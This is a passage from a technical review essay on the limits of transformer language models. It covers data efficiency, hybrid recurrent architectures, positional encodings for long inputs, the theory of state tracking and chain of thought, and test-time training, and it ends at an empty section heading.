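Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives the standard reply to calls for more built-in structure. Sutton argued that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that general methods, chiefly search and learning, overtake this approach as computation gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The Vision Transformer, published a year later, fits the pattern.

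The argument is weaker when data doesn't grow along with computation. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained standard transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Bigger models always fitted the training text better, but beyond a certain size their test scores levelled off or fell. Grammar scores stopped improving at smaller sizes, while scores for knowledge about the properties of things kept improving with more parameters. Training for longer made the results worse.

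Gülbahar and colleagues then added computation without adding many parameters by applying a single layer 16 or 24 times in a row, which assumes that the same operation is useful at every depth. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) tried a different assumption in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. In some of their attention heads, a token receives information about how it relates to an earlier token and where that earlier token is, instead of the earlier token's content. The idea comes partly from experiments in which seven-month-old infants learned a pattern such as ABA from a few syllables and recognised it in new ones.

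| Change to the architecture | Words of training text | Standard transformer, BLiMP | Changed model, BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational attention heads | 10 million | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| One layer applied 16 times | 10 million | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| One layer applied 24 times | 100 million | 79.7% | 80.7% |

Both changes to the architecture raised the score, but neither added more than 2.5 points. Training the standard transformer on ten times as much text added nearly ten. Brasoveanu and colleagues' two models also differed in other details, and replacing more of the ordinary heads with relational ones lowered the score. The repeated layer takes much more computation, so it is worthwhile only where text is the scarce resource.

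Text is already scarce for languages with few written records, and may become scarce for everyone. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A training run of 36 trillion tokens already uses about an eighth of that total.

### The same data, a different architecture

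A direct test of Kiruluta's claim would train two architectures on the same text. The Allen Institute for AI came close with two models of about 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a transformer, while Olmo Hybrid replaces three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent and carry a state forward from token to token. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

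After the main training run of up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and behind in code (17.1 against 19.6). After the next stage of training, it was ahead in every group of the developers' standard tests. The hybrid had slightly more parameters and some different settings, including a larger batch size in the later stage, but a saving of a third to a half is probably much more than these differences would explain. The saving counts against a simple reading of Sutton, because a built-in mechanism for carrying a summary still reduced the data needed at trillions of tokens. The researchers attribute the gain to expressive power, and the experiment can't separate that from inductive bias.

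*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examined which tokens account for the difference. The hybrid gave the correct next token about 3.9% more probability on average when it was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "of". On long passages that repeated earlier text, its advantage almost vanished. In a test where the model had to close a bracket or tag opened up to 1,024 tokens earlier, the transformer did better. Both tasks depend on looking things up in the earlier text, which attention has built in.

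### Invented facts and brittleness

The comparison of Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid is also the closest thing to a test of whether weak built-in assumptions cause models to invent facts. To establish this, researchers would have to train different architectures on equal data, give them the same further training, and count how often each gives a false answer when it could have declined to answer. The published scores for the two Olmo models count only correct answers. On general question answering, the final base models were nearly equal, at 72.9 for the hybrid and 72.5 for the transformer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the hybrid led by 41.7 to 37.2. The hybrid therefore answers somewhat more questions correctly, but the scores don't measure whether it gives fewer false answers when it could decline.

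Factual errors also have a good explanation that doesn't involve the architecture. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that a model trained only to predict text will get some facts wrong whatever its design, because arbitrary facts follow no pattern. They expect a model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once. Further training then encourages guessing if tests give no credit for "I don't know". An architecture with coherence or smoothness built in, as Kiruluta proposes, would have no more information about those birthdays than a transformer.

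The link to brittleness is no better established. Convolutional networks have a strong built-in assumption of locality, yet in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make such networks misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Locality helps a network learn from fewer pictures, but it evidently doesn't make the network robust to every kind of change.

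### Inputs longer than any in training

The claim about length has more support. Even within the lengths a model supports, accuracy often falls as the input grows. Beyond the training length, the training examples also don't determine what the model should do. A rule that works at every length and a shortcut that works only up to 4,096 tokens fit a training set of 4,096-token texts equally well, and weak built-in assumptions do little to favor the general rule.

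Position signals are the clearest case. A model that learns one vector per position from 4,096-token texts has no trained vector for position 4,097. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their sine and cosine waves would extend to longer texts, but Press, Smith and Lewis showed in 2021 that prediction got worse soon after the training length. Their own method, ALiBi, drops the position vectors and subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Models trained with ALiBi on short texts kept predicting well on longer ones, so a stronger built-in assumption helped in this case.

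ALiBi achieves this partly by giving almost no weight to most of a long text. In a model with eight heads, the smallest penalty is 1/256 per token. At that rate, the attention score of a token 32,000 places back drops by 125, and softmax shrinks its weight by a factor of e¹²⁵. This hardly affects average prediction, since the next word mostly depends on nearby text, but the model can't retrieve a fact from far back.

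Most current models use rotary embeddings instead, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. The model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, pair number i contributes to the score

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\left(\varphi+(m-n)\,\theta_i\right),\qquad \theta_i=10000^{-2i/d}$$

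where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before turning, and d is the length of the query. Only the distance m − n matters, so a relation learned at the start of a text also works at the end. With d = 128 there are 64 pairs. The fastest turns by 57° per token, and the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn.

Suppose a model trains on texts of 4,096 tokens. Its slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by at most 27° in training, but by 217° at a distance of 32,768 tokens. If the query and key vectors in this pair were aligned before rotation, the pair's contribution to the attention score falls from 0.89 of its maximum at the edge of the training range to −0.80 at the longer distance, so it lowers a score that it should raise.

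The simplest remedy is to divide every position by eight, so that 32,768 tokens fit within the range of angles seen in training. This makes nearby tokens harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns by only 7° from one token to the next. YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published in 2023, stretches the slow pairs fully, the intermediate pairs partly, and the fastest pairs not at all, since those have gone through every angle many times in training. Developers usually follow this with a short period of training on long texts.

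A newer method, DroPE, removes the rotary embeddings after most of the training is done and then trains the model a little further without them. The *Olmo Hybrid* researchers expected this to suit their model because its recurrent layers already track order. They compared scores on RULER, the set of synthetic long-context tasks, after 100 billion tokens of training on long texts:

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
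|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, changing the architecture gained 6 points and changing the position method gained another 8. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid was slightly worse. Olmo 3 is also a weak baseline for long inputs, because three quarters of its layers use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better, and there is no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE.

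### The best length to train on

Training on long texts from the start would avoid the need to extrapolate, but it can worsen performance on short inputs. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained transformers with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. They cut the same books into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens and kept the number of tokens and training steps equal. On ordinary short inputs, scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at a training length of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. Performance declined steadily beyond those lengths at every model size.

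Their explanation is that a model can reduce its errors either by storing knowledge in its weights or by finding it in the context. If a long context contains the answer, the model has less reason to store it. Several results fit this explanation. When the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the early gains and the later losses disappeared. As the training length increased, updates became relatively smaller in the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much factual knowledge, and relatively larger in the attention layers.

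In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many of the documents were relevant. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the right answer. However, they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. Since the architecture was the same throughout, this brittleness came from the training data.

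The study didn't test long inputs, and its largest pretrained model is about a tenth the size of Olmo 3, so the optimum of 2,048 tokens doesn't apply to a model that has to read whole books. The larger Olmo models show a similar decline in performance. After the stage of training on long texts, Olmo 3's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.6 and Olmo Hybrid's from 61.2 to 55.1, although the different mix of texts in that stage may be partly responsible.

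## State tracking in a network with no recurrence

Kiruluta's fourth criticism is that a transformer has fixed weights and no internal state that evolves over time. The lack of an internal state matters most when a text describes a changing situation, such as a chess game or a running program, because the answer depends on the order of many small changes and no single passage contains it. Mozer and colleagues argue that the transformer's architecture makes such tasks hard. Their argument is strong for a model that has to answer immediately, but much weaker for one that can first write out intermediate steps, although those steps use extra tokens.

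### Why a state climbs through the layers

In a shell game, the state is the position of the ball, and each swap of two cups is an input. The rule sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) computes the new position from the old position and the latest swap. A recurrent network can apply this rule at every token with the same layer, however long the game lasts.

A transformer layer can't update a state from one token to the next, because it reads only what the layer below has computed for the earlier tokens. If layer 5 works out the ball's position after one swap, layer 6 is the first that can use it to work out the position after the next swap. An 80-layer model that works this way reaches its top layer 75 swaps later. The shallow layers at later tokens also can't read what a deep layer has worked out.

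A small example is the story about Fred and the fishing pole, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from reading "bank" as a river bank to reading it as a financial one. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun studied such errors in 2025 in a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with a technique that translates a model's internal vectors into words. In the shallow layers, the vector for "bank" still mixed both meanings, and it represented the river bank alone only in deeper layers. If layer 6 resolves the meaning, later tokens can use the result only from layer 7 upwards. Before that they have only the ambiguous vector, so a mention of an ATM can lead the model to the financial meaning.

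The number-guessing game is weaker evidence for a depth limit. Gemini 3 (Fast) gave answers that no number satisfies, but it only had to compare the third guess with two earlier ones in its context. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 as its secret number in its written reasoning and answered "lower" to 60, but answered "lower" again when the user guessed 42. The number was in its context, so the model failed to look something up, which transformers normally do best. Training is a likelier cause than depth, and Mozer and colleagues note that the developers of other models may have trained them to avoid this particular failure.

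### Combining updates in pairs

An 80-layer transformer can handle far more than 80 updates, because it doesn't have to apply them one at a time. Suppose three cups stand in places 1, 2 and 3, and someone makes the swaps 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 1–2, 2–3, 1–2, 1–3 and 1–2. A ball that starts in place 1 is in place 2 after the first swap, then 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2 after the others. Tracking it one swap at a time takes eight steps.

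The alternative is to work out the combined effect of consecutive swaps first. Let 213 stand for the swap that sends a ball from place 1 to place 2, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 3. The next swap, 132, sends a ball from place 2 to place 3. Together they send a ball from 1 to 3, so their combined effect, 312, begins with a 3.

| Round | Effects after the round |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 321, 213, 132, 213, 321, 213 |
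| 1 | 312, 312, 231, 312 |
| 2 | 231, 123 |
| 3 | 231 |

The result, 231, sends the ball from place 1 to place 2, as before. The same layers can combine all the pairs in a round at once, so a transformer needs only a few layers per round. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. This works because any sequence of swaps of three cups has one of only six overall effects, so a combined effect takes no more space to store than a single swap. Mozer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Guo and Andreas as evidence that trained transformers learn to combine updates in this way.

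Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned the idea into an exact construction. It covers every task in which the state is one of a fixed list, and for inputs of n tokens it needs

$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens, and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B are enough for 262,144. The paper itself gives 107 and about 440,000, which leave out the rounding.

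A second construction determines whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points, a simple model of multi-step reasoning. It needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. It also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace. For 128 points, that is about 2.1 million tokens, twice as many as GPT 5.6 Sol accepts.

### What training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Repeatedly adding bits in pairs computes the parity of n bits in log₂ n rounds, yet Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't train transformers to learn parity.

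Merrill and Sabharwal tested a harder task, in which each token rearranges five objects and the model has to give the overall effect so far. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, a set that mathematicians call A₅. They trained transformers of different sizes on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, and recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95%. The number of layers, d, that a model needed to reach position n closely followed

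$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8$$

On the fitted line, a 6-layer network can track state over about 23 tokens, and a 24-layer network, the deepest tested, over about 313. Doubling the length of the vectors in a 6-layer network added only about seven tokens, so reaching 313 tokens that way would take vectors of more than 500 trillion numbers.

Training therefore produced solutions at least as shallow as the construction at these lengths, since the formula gives 41 layers for 313 tokens. The researchers kept only the best of several training runs for each size, so the results do not show how reliably training produces such solutions. The training data also gave the correct running result at every token. Ordinary text rarely does this, so a language model may learn much less about tracking a state from it.

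### What one pass through the network can't compute

In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits with majority gates. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, this limit holds if numerical precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If precision is fixed, as in real hardware, the limit is the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't compute parity for strings of every length.

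*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a 1989 theorem by Barrington to argue that tracking the cups in a shell game falls outside TC⁰ once there are five cups. Rearrangements of three or four objects have a structure that TC⁰ circuits can exploit. Rearrangements of five objects lack it, and combining them is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The same applies to tracking coins traded among five people, and to tracking a chess game in which each move gives only the starting and target squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. The cup task in LEAPS has five cups on each table, and even the best models lost accuracy on it as the input grew.

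All of this assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most complexity theorists believe so, but a proof seems far off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. Nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis in October shows that widely held conjectures can be false.

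The theorems also leave open the length at which failures begin. If a task has a maximum length, some fixed-depth network can always solve it, at worst by storing all the answers. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues reply in their 2024 survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that context windows keep growing, so results for unlimited length remain relevant. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction suggests that in an 80-layer model, depth alone need not cause failures until the input has hundreds of thousands of updates.

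### Writing the state down

A model can get around the limit by writing intermediate steps as tokens before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. In the shell game, it writes the ball's position after the first swap. That position is now a token in the context, so the lowest layers can read it and combine it with the next swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* as resetting the depth of the result to zero. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. At each step, attention fetches the two inputs of one gate, the feed-forward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down.

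In one set of experiments, small transformers had to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a chain of thought, they solved the task. The chain-of-thought training examples contained the intermediate results, so the gain might have come from that extra information alone. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back, and those models still failed.

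The chain has to grow with the input. If it has only about log n tokens, a circuit can try every possible chain at the same time. With a vocabulary of two symbols and log₂ n steps, for example, there are only n chains, so the whole computation stays in TC⁰. Longer chains add power in stages:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
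| In proportion to n | Every task with a fixed list of states, but nothing that takes more than about n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can compute |

In the results in the lower rows, the model uses the text as working memory. To imitate a computer, it writes down what it stores and where. To read a location, it uses attention to find the most recent token about that location. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives the usual caution that these theorems don't show that a model can learn to use its steps well.

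### The cost in tokens

If a model follows 10,000 swaps and writes the positions of five cups after each one, at one token per cup, it writes 50,000 tokens. In MiniMax M2.7, those tokens would add 12.7 GB to the KV cache. Errors also compound over so many steps.

A deeper model can write down the state less often. If its layers can combine 300 swaps in one pass, it has to write down the state only about 33 times for 10,000 swaps. The number of tokens still grows in proportion to the length, but with a much smaller constant. A model that can run code can also write a short program that applies the swaps, which avoids most of those tokens.

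For some tasks, the number of intermediate tokens has to grow with the input, under certain assumptions. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (Baliga and Kim, 2026) proves that a transformer of fixed size almost never gets the whole product of two random N-bit numbers right if it writes fewer intermediate tokens than some fixed fraction of N. Baliga and Kim also constructed a model with one layer and one head that always succeeds with a number of tokens proportional to N. Their lower bound doesn't cover ordinary softmax attention, because it assumes that each head retrieves only a fixed number of earlier tokens. The bound is also very low. For a model with one layer and one head, it rules out success with up to N/4096 intermediate tokens, which is 244 for million-bit numbers.

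Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a "cop out" for everyday inferences, such as working out what "bank" means, because people make these without deliberate reasoning and then use the results consistently. A model that has to write such inferences down uses up its context window and does more computation than it needs. Their objection is about efficiency, and they concede that writing out steps removes the depth limit.

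### A state that only grows

The claim that a transformer has no state also needs qualifying, because the KV cache fits the formula sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) during generation. Each new token changes the cache, and the next prediction depends on it.

Many apparent state-tracking tasks are easy for a transformer because its cache keeps an entry for every earlier token. In the 1990s, researchers tested recurrent networks on the latch problem, which requires a network to hold one piece of information from early in a sequence until much later. That problem was a large part of the motivation for the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect its memory, but a transformer can look the information up. A story about several characters is often just as easy, since finding the last sentence that says where Anna went may be enough to answer where she is. A chain of updates arises only when the sentences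 depend on one another, as in "Anna went to the room that Ben had just left".

However, the model can't revise its cached entries. After it processes "bank", the cached vectors from the shallow layers stay ambiguous, even if the deeper layers resolve the word's meaning.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that transformers can also compute a compact summary of the past. They looked for belief states, which are the probabilities that a hidden source is in each of its possible states. One of their examples is a source that endlessly cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. At first, all three points in the cycle are equally likely. If an observer then sees a 1, it has a two-thirds chance of being the fixed 1 and a one-third chance of being the random digit. If another 1 follows, the first must have been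 the fixed 1 and the second the random digit, so the next digit is certain to be 0.

The researchers trained small transformers to predict such sources, then used linear regression to look for the correct probabilities in the models' internal vectors. For a source with three hidden conditions, the probabilities that an ideal observer would reach form a fractal pattern. The regression found nearly the same pattern in a plane within the model's vectors of 64 numbers. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the pattern collapsed, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the method.

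A second source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on both. Many of its belief states give the same odds for the next token, so a model could in principle ignore the differences between them, but this model did not. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) and poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all layers.

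This shows that a network without recurrence can represent more than it needs to predict the next token. The evidence about long texts is limited, because the sources had only a few hidden conditions and a regression can find information that the network doesn't use. A transformer also computes each belief from the earlier tokens instead of updating its previous belief in place, so the depth limit can still apply when the hidden situation is complicated.

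### Recurrence that doesn't track state

State-space models carry a state from token to token, and people often expect them to track state better than transformers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two popular designs, S4 and Mamba, also stay within TC⁰. Both multiply the old state by a matrix and add a term for the new token. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so it needs only powers of one matrix, which constant-depth circuits can compute. Mamba's matrix depends on the token, but it only scales each number in the state separately. These scalings give the same result in any order, whereas changing the order of two swaps can change the result.

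Merrill and colleagues gave models sequences of up to about 20 rearrangements from A₅ and looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and the transformer often needed the most.

The team also tested a different set of 60 operations, for which TC⁰ circuits do exist. The same three designs again needed more layers for longer sequences. Either the designs can't express those circuits or training can't find them, so a model may fail to learn a task even when the task is in TC⁰.

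The researchers removed the limit with a small change to the state-space model. They let each token choose a full matrix, which can mix the numbers in the state, and one layer then learned A₅ as well as the recurrent network did. Training can still run partly in parallel because matrices, like swaps, can be combined in pairs. Mozer and colleagues point to a similar result for DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. The matrices in its original version could shrink or keep parts of the state but not reverse their sign. A swap needs a reversal, since exchanging the two numbers in (1, −1) gives (−1, 1). Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that allowing negative factors lets the model track more kinds of state than an ordinary transformer can and still train in parallel.

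### Looped, block-recurrent and latent-thought models

Researchers have also added recurrence to the transformer itself. These designs escape the depth limit only if they pass results from deep layers to the shallow layers of later tokens.

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times to the whole input. Mozer and colleagues point out that all tokens go through the loops together, so the state still moves up through the layers, and a fixed number of loops only makes the network deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that loops can do more if their number grows with the input length n. With eight layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and nine final layers, one set of weights can track any state from a fixed list at any length. That is 89 layers for 1,000 tokens and 169 for a million. The two results are compatible because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem requires updates that the model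 can combine in pairs. Some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably don't allow this, and for them even log n loops would be too few.

Block-recurrent transformers read a text in blocks and pass a memory from one block to the next. The output of the deep layers in one block can feed the shallow layers in the next, so the model can use all its layers again to update the state in each block. The depth limit still applies within a block. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 100 sequential passes, instead of the 100,000 that a network with recurrence at every token would need. The memory has a limited size, so it can lose details that a full cache would keep.

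Latent-thought models, such as COCONUT by Hao and colleagues, feed an internal vector back into the model as its next input instead of turning it into a word. This adds depth, as a chain of thought does, and a vector can hold more than a single token. But according to Mozer and colleagues, some of these designs can't carry a state from one input token to the next, so they are still subject to the limit.

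| Design | Does it escape the depth limit? |
|---|---|
| Looped transformer, fixed number of loops | No |
| Looped transformer, about log n loops | Yes, for states from a fixed list |
| Block-recurrent transformer | Between blocks, but not within them |
| Transformer with feedback from deep to shallow layers at every token | Yes |
| Latent-thought model | Only if the thoughts carry the state forward |
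| S4 and Mamba | No |
| State-space model with a full matrix for each token | Yes, for states from a fixed list |

Mozer and colleagues judge block-recurrent, feedback and latent-thought models by how information moves through the networks. They give no scores for these models on long inputs, so it is unclear how well the models track state in practice. The strongest evidence at scale comes from Olmo Hybrid, which has recurrent layers and needed far less training text than a comparable transformer, but that comparison didn't isolate state tracking.

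The main obstacle to adding recurrence is training. An ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once because the correct earlier tokens are already available. A model that can apply any update rule indefinitely must compute its states one after another, which leaves much of a modern processor idle. Mozer and colleagues suggest training mostly as an ordinary transformer and adding the recurrent connections only later.

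## Fixed weights and learning during use

Kiruluta's fourth criticism also concerns learning. In Kiruluta's notation, a transformer chooses each new token by

$$x_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(x\mid x_{\le t})$$

where θ stands for the weights and x with the index ≤ t for the context. The weights are the same at every step and for every user, so a model can use what it learns on the job only while that information is in the context. Suppose a programmer explains a project's naming rules on Monday and the software clears the context overnight. On Tuesday the programmer has to explain them again. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

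Models need long contexts in large part because their weights are fixed during use. A person who reads and hears 50,000 words in a working day takes in about 65,000 tokens. At that rate, they would fill a million-token window in about 15 working days and take in about 16 million tokens in a year of 250 working days. People forget most of this, but what they learn changes how they work. A model that stored its experience in its weights could do something similar, because the number of weights doesn't grow.

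### Learning from examples in the context

The standard substitute for updating the weights during use is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a fact or a task from its prompt. For example, if the prompt contains a few customer messages labelled "refund" or "delivery", the model can label the next one in the same way. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on the same material.

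Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Some of the material described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test was to pick the right name given only the description. Fine-tuned models scored close to zero because they always picked names that they had seen as answers in training. The model scored almost perfectly when it had all the material in its context.

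In-context learning also did better on logical deductions from made-up facts. But neither method did well when the material gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

The weights can hold such knowledge in a usable form if the training material is richer. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase the material, reverse its statements and draw conclusions from it in context. When they added these texts to the training data, fine-tuning matched in-context learning and often did better. For the in-context tests on the largest sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because a longer context confused the model.

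Earlier comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning disagreed about which is better. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out flaws in several of them. One comparison, for example, used a larger model for fine-tuning than for in-context learning.

### A memory network that learns while it reads

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it is in use. *Titans* (2025), by researchers at Google, combines attention over a limited window with a small memory network M. The model computes a key k and a value v for each token, as attention does, and measures how well M produces the value from the key:

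$$\ell=\lVert M(k)-v\rVert^2$$

It then changes M's weights by a step of gradient descent, which reduces this error.

The earlier linear attention example shows how this differs from a running sum. The keys for "The", "cat" and "sat" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). Suppose M is a 2 × 2 table that starts with zeros, and each step removes the whole error for the current token. After the first two tokens, M returns (10, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 10) for the key (0, 1). For the key of "sat", M already returns the correct value, (10, 10), so the error is zero and M doesn't change. The query (0, 1) now returns exactly the value of "cat", (0, 10), whereas linear attention returned (5, 10).

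These three values happen to fit the table perfectly. A long text has far more keys than a network of fixed size can match exactly, so the memory also needs a way to forget. The full update is

$$S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

Here θ sets the size of the new step and α sets how much of the old memory the model discards. The factor η carries over part of the previous change, so the tokens that follow a surprising one also affect the memory. The model computes all three from the text.

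The memory network, used alone, found a pass-key hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 96% of the time, compared with 5% for the state-space model Mamba 2. The comparison did not include a transformer with full attention.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the Titans design from its description because the Titans team had not released its code. In the small models they tested for *Titans Revisited*, adding the memory gave better results than attention alone but did not always beat the standard methods. When they froze everything except the memory and kept updating it on new text, scores changed only in the fourth decimal place. Their sequences had at most 512 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about long contexts.

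### Training on the text itself

A memory that links keys to values doesn't directly learn to predict text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the same loss as ordinary training, which is the error in predicting the next token. Their model reads as follows:

1. Read about 1,000 tokens, using attention over a sliding window of 8,000, and predict each next token with the current weights.
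2. Average the prediction errors.
3. Adjust the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers to reduce that average. The embeddings, the attention matrices and the other layers stay frozen.
4. Continue with the next 1,000 tokens, using the adjusted weights.

The model keeps only the adjusted weights and the most recent 8,000 tokens. Each batch takes the same amount of work, so reading time is proportional to the length of the text, and the time per generated token doesn't depend on that length. With 3 billion parameters, the model read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention.

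How much a model gains from updating its weights during reading depends heavily on its starting weights. In a toy test, a model without attention could see only the last token, and updating its weights during reading barely helped after ordinary training. When the starting weights were instead trained so that predictions would be good after the updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. This training is slow because it has to train through the updates. At a context of 8,000 tokens, where most training takes place, it was 3.4 times slower than training with full attention.

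The large model predicted text better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, but most of that advantage came from early tokens and was present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because the model's starting weights only need to suit the next 1,000 tokens, while ordinary weights have to suit the whole text. The better average is therefore weak evidence that the model makes good use of distant text.

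The needle test gives stronger evidence against it. At 128,000 tokens the model found the pass-key 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. A window of 8,000 tokens covers 6% of that length, so the model apparently found the pass-key only when it was still inside the window.

### Results against full attention

Later designs differ mainly in how much attention they keep. Hope, the model in *Nested Learning*, keeps none and combines a memory like that of Titans with several feed-forward networks that update at different intervals. *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) adds memory networks to the first four layers of a small Llama model and leaves full attention in the others. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps full attention throughout Qwen3-4B and updates one matrix in the feed-forward networks.

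| Design | Attention kept | Test | With test-time training | Full attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | Window of 8,000 tokens | One pass-key, 128,000 tokens | 6% | 99% |
| Hope | None | Several similar keys, 16,000 tokens | 14.8% | 61.4% |
| Titan-Llama | Full, except in four layers | One hidden item, 32,000 tokens | 78.7% | 99.3% |
| Titan-Llama | Full, except in four layers | Several questions, 32,000 tokens | 34.5% | 83.5% |
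| Feng and colleagues | Full in every layer | RULER average, 128,000 tokens | 77.0% | 74.8% |

Test-time training has therefore been a useful addition to full attention but a poor replacement for it when a task needs exact details. The method in the last row gains little, and its computation still grows quadratically with context length. Titan-Llama, however, beat full attention at picking out one of several similar keys at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Its training texts had at most 16,000 tokens, which may explain part of the fall at 32,000.

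Some recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for the updates. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that sending the full prediction error back through every updated layer would take too much computation during use and prevent the model from processing blocks of text in parallel. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) uses one memory for all layers, so the updates for each block merge into a single operation.

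These designs do not yet answer the original complaint about lasting learning. Feng and colleagues reset the updated weights at the end of each document so that one text doesn't affect the next. *ATLAS* (2025) prefers the name "test time memorization" because the model normally loses everything it has learned when it clears the memory. The updated weights in these designs are a compressed form of the context.

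### Objections to keeping the changes

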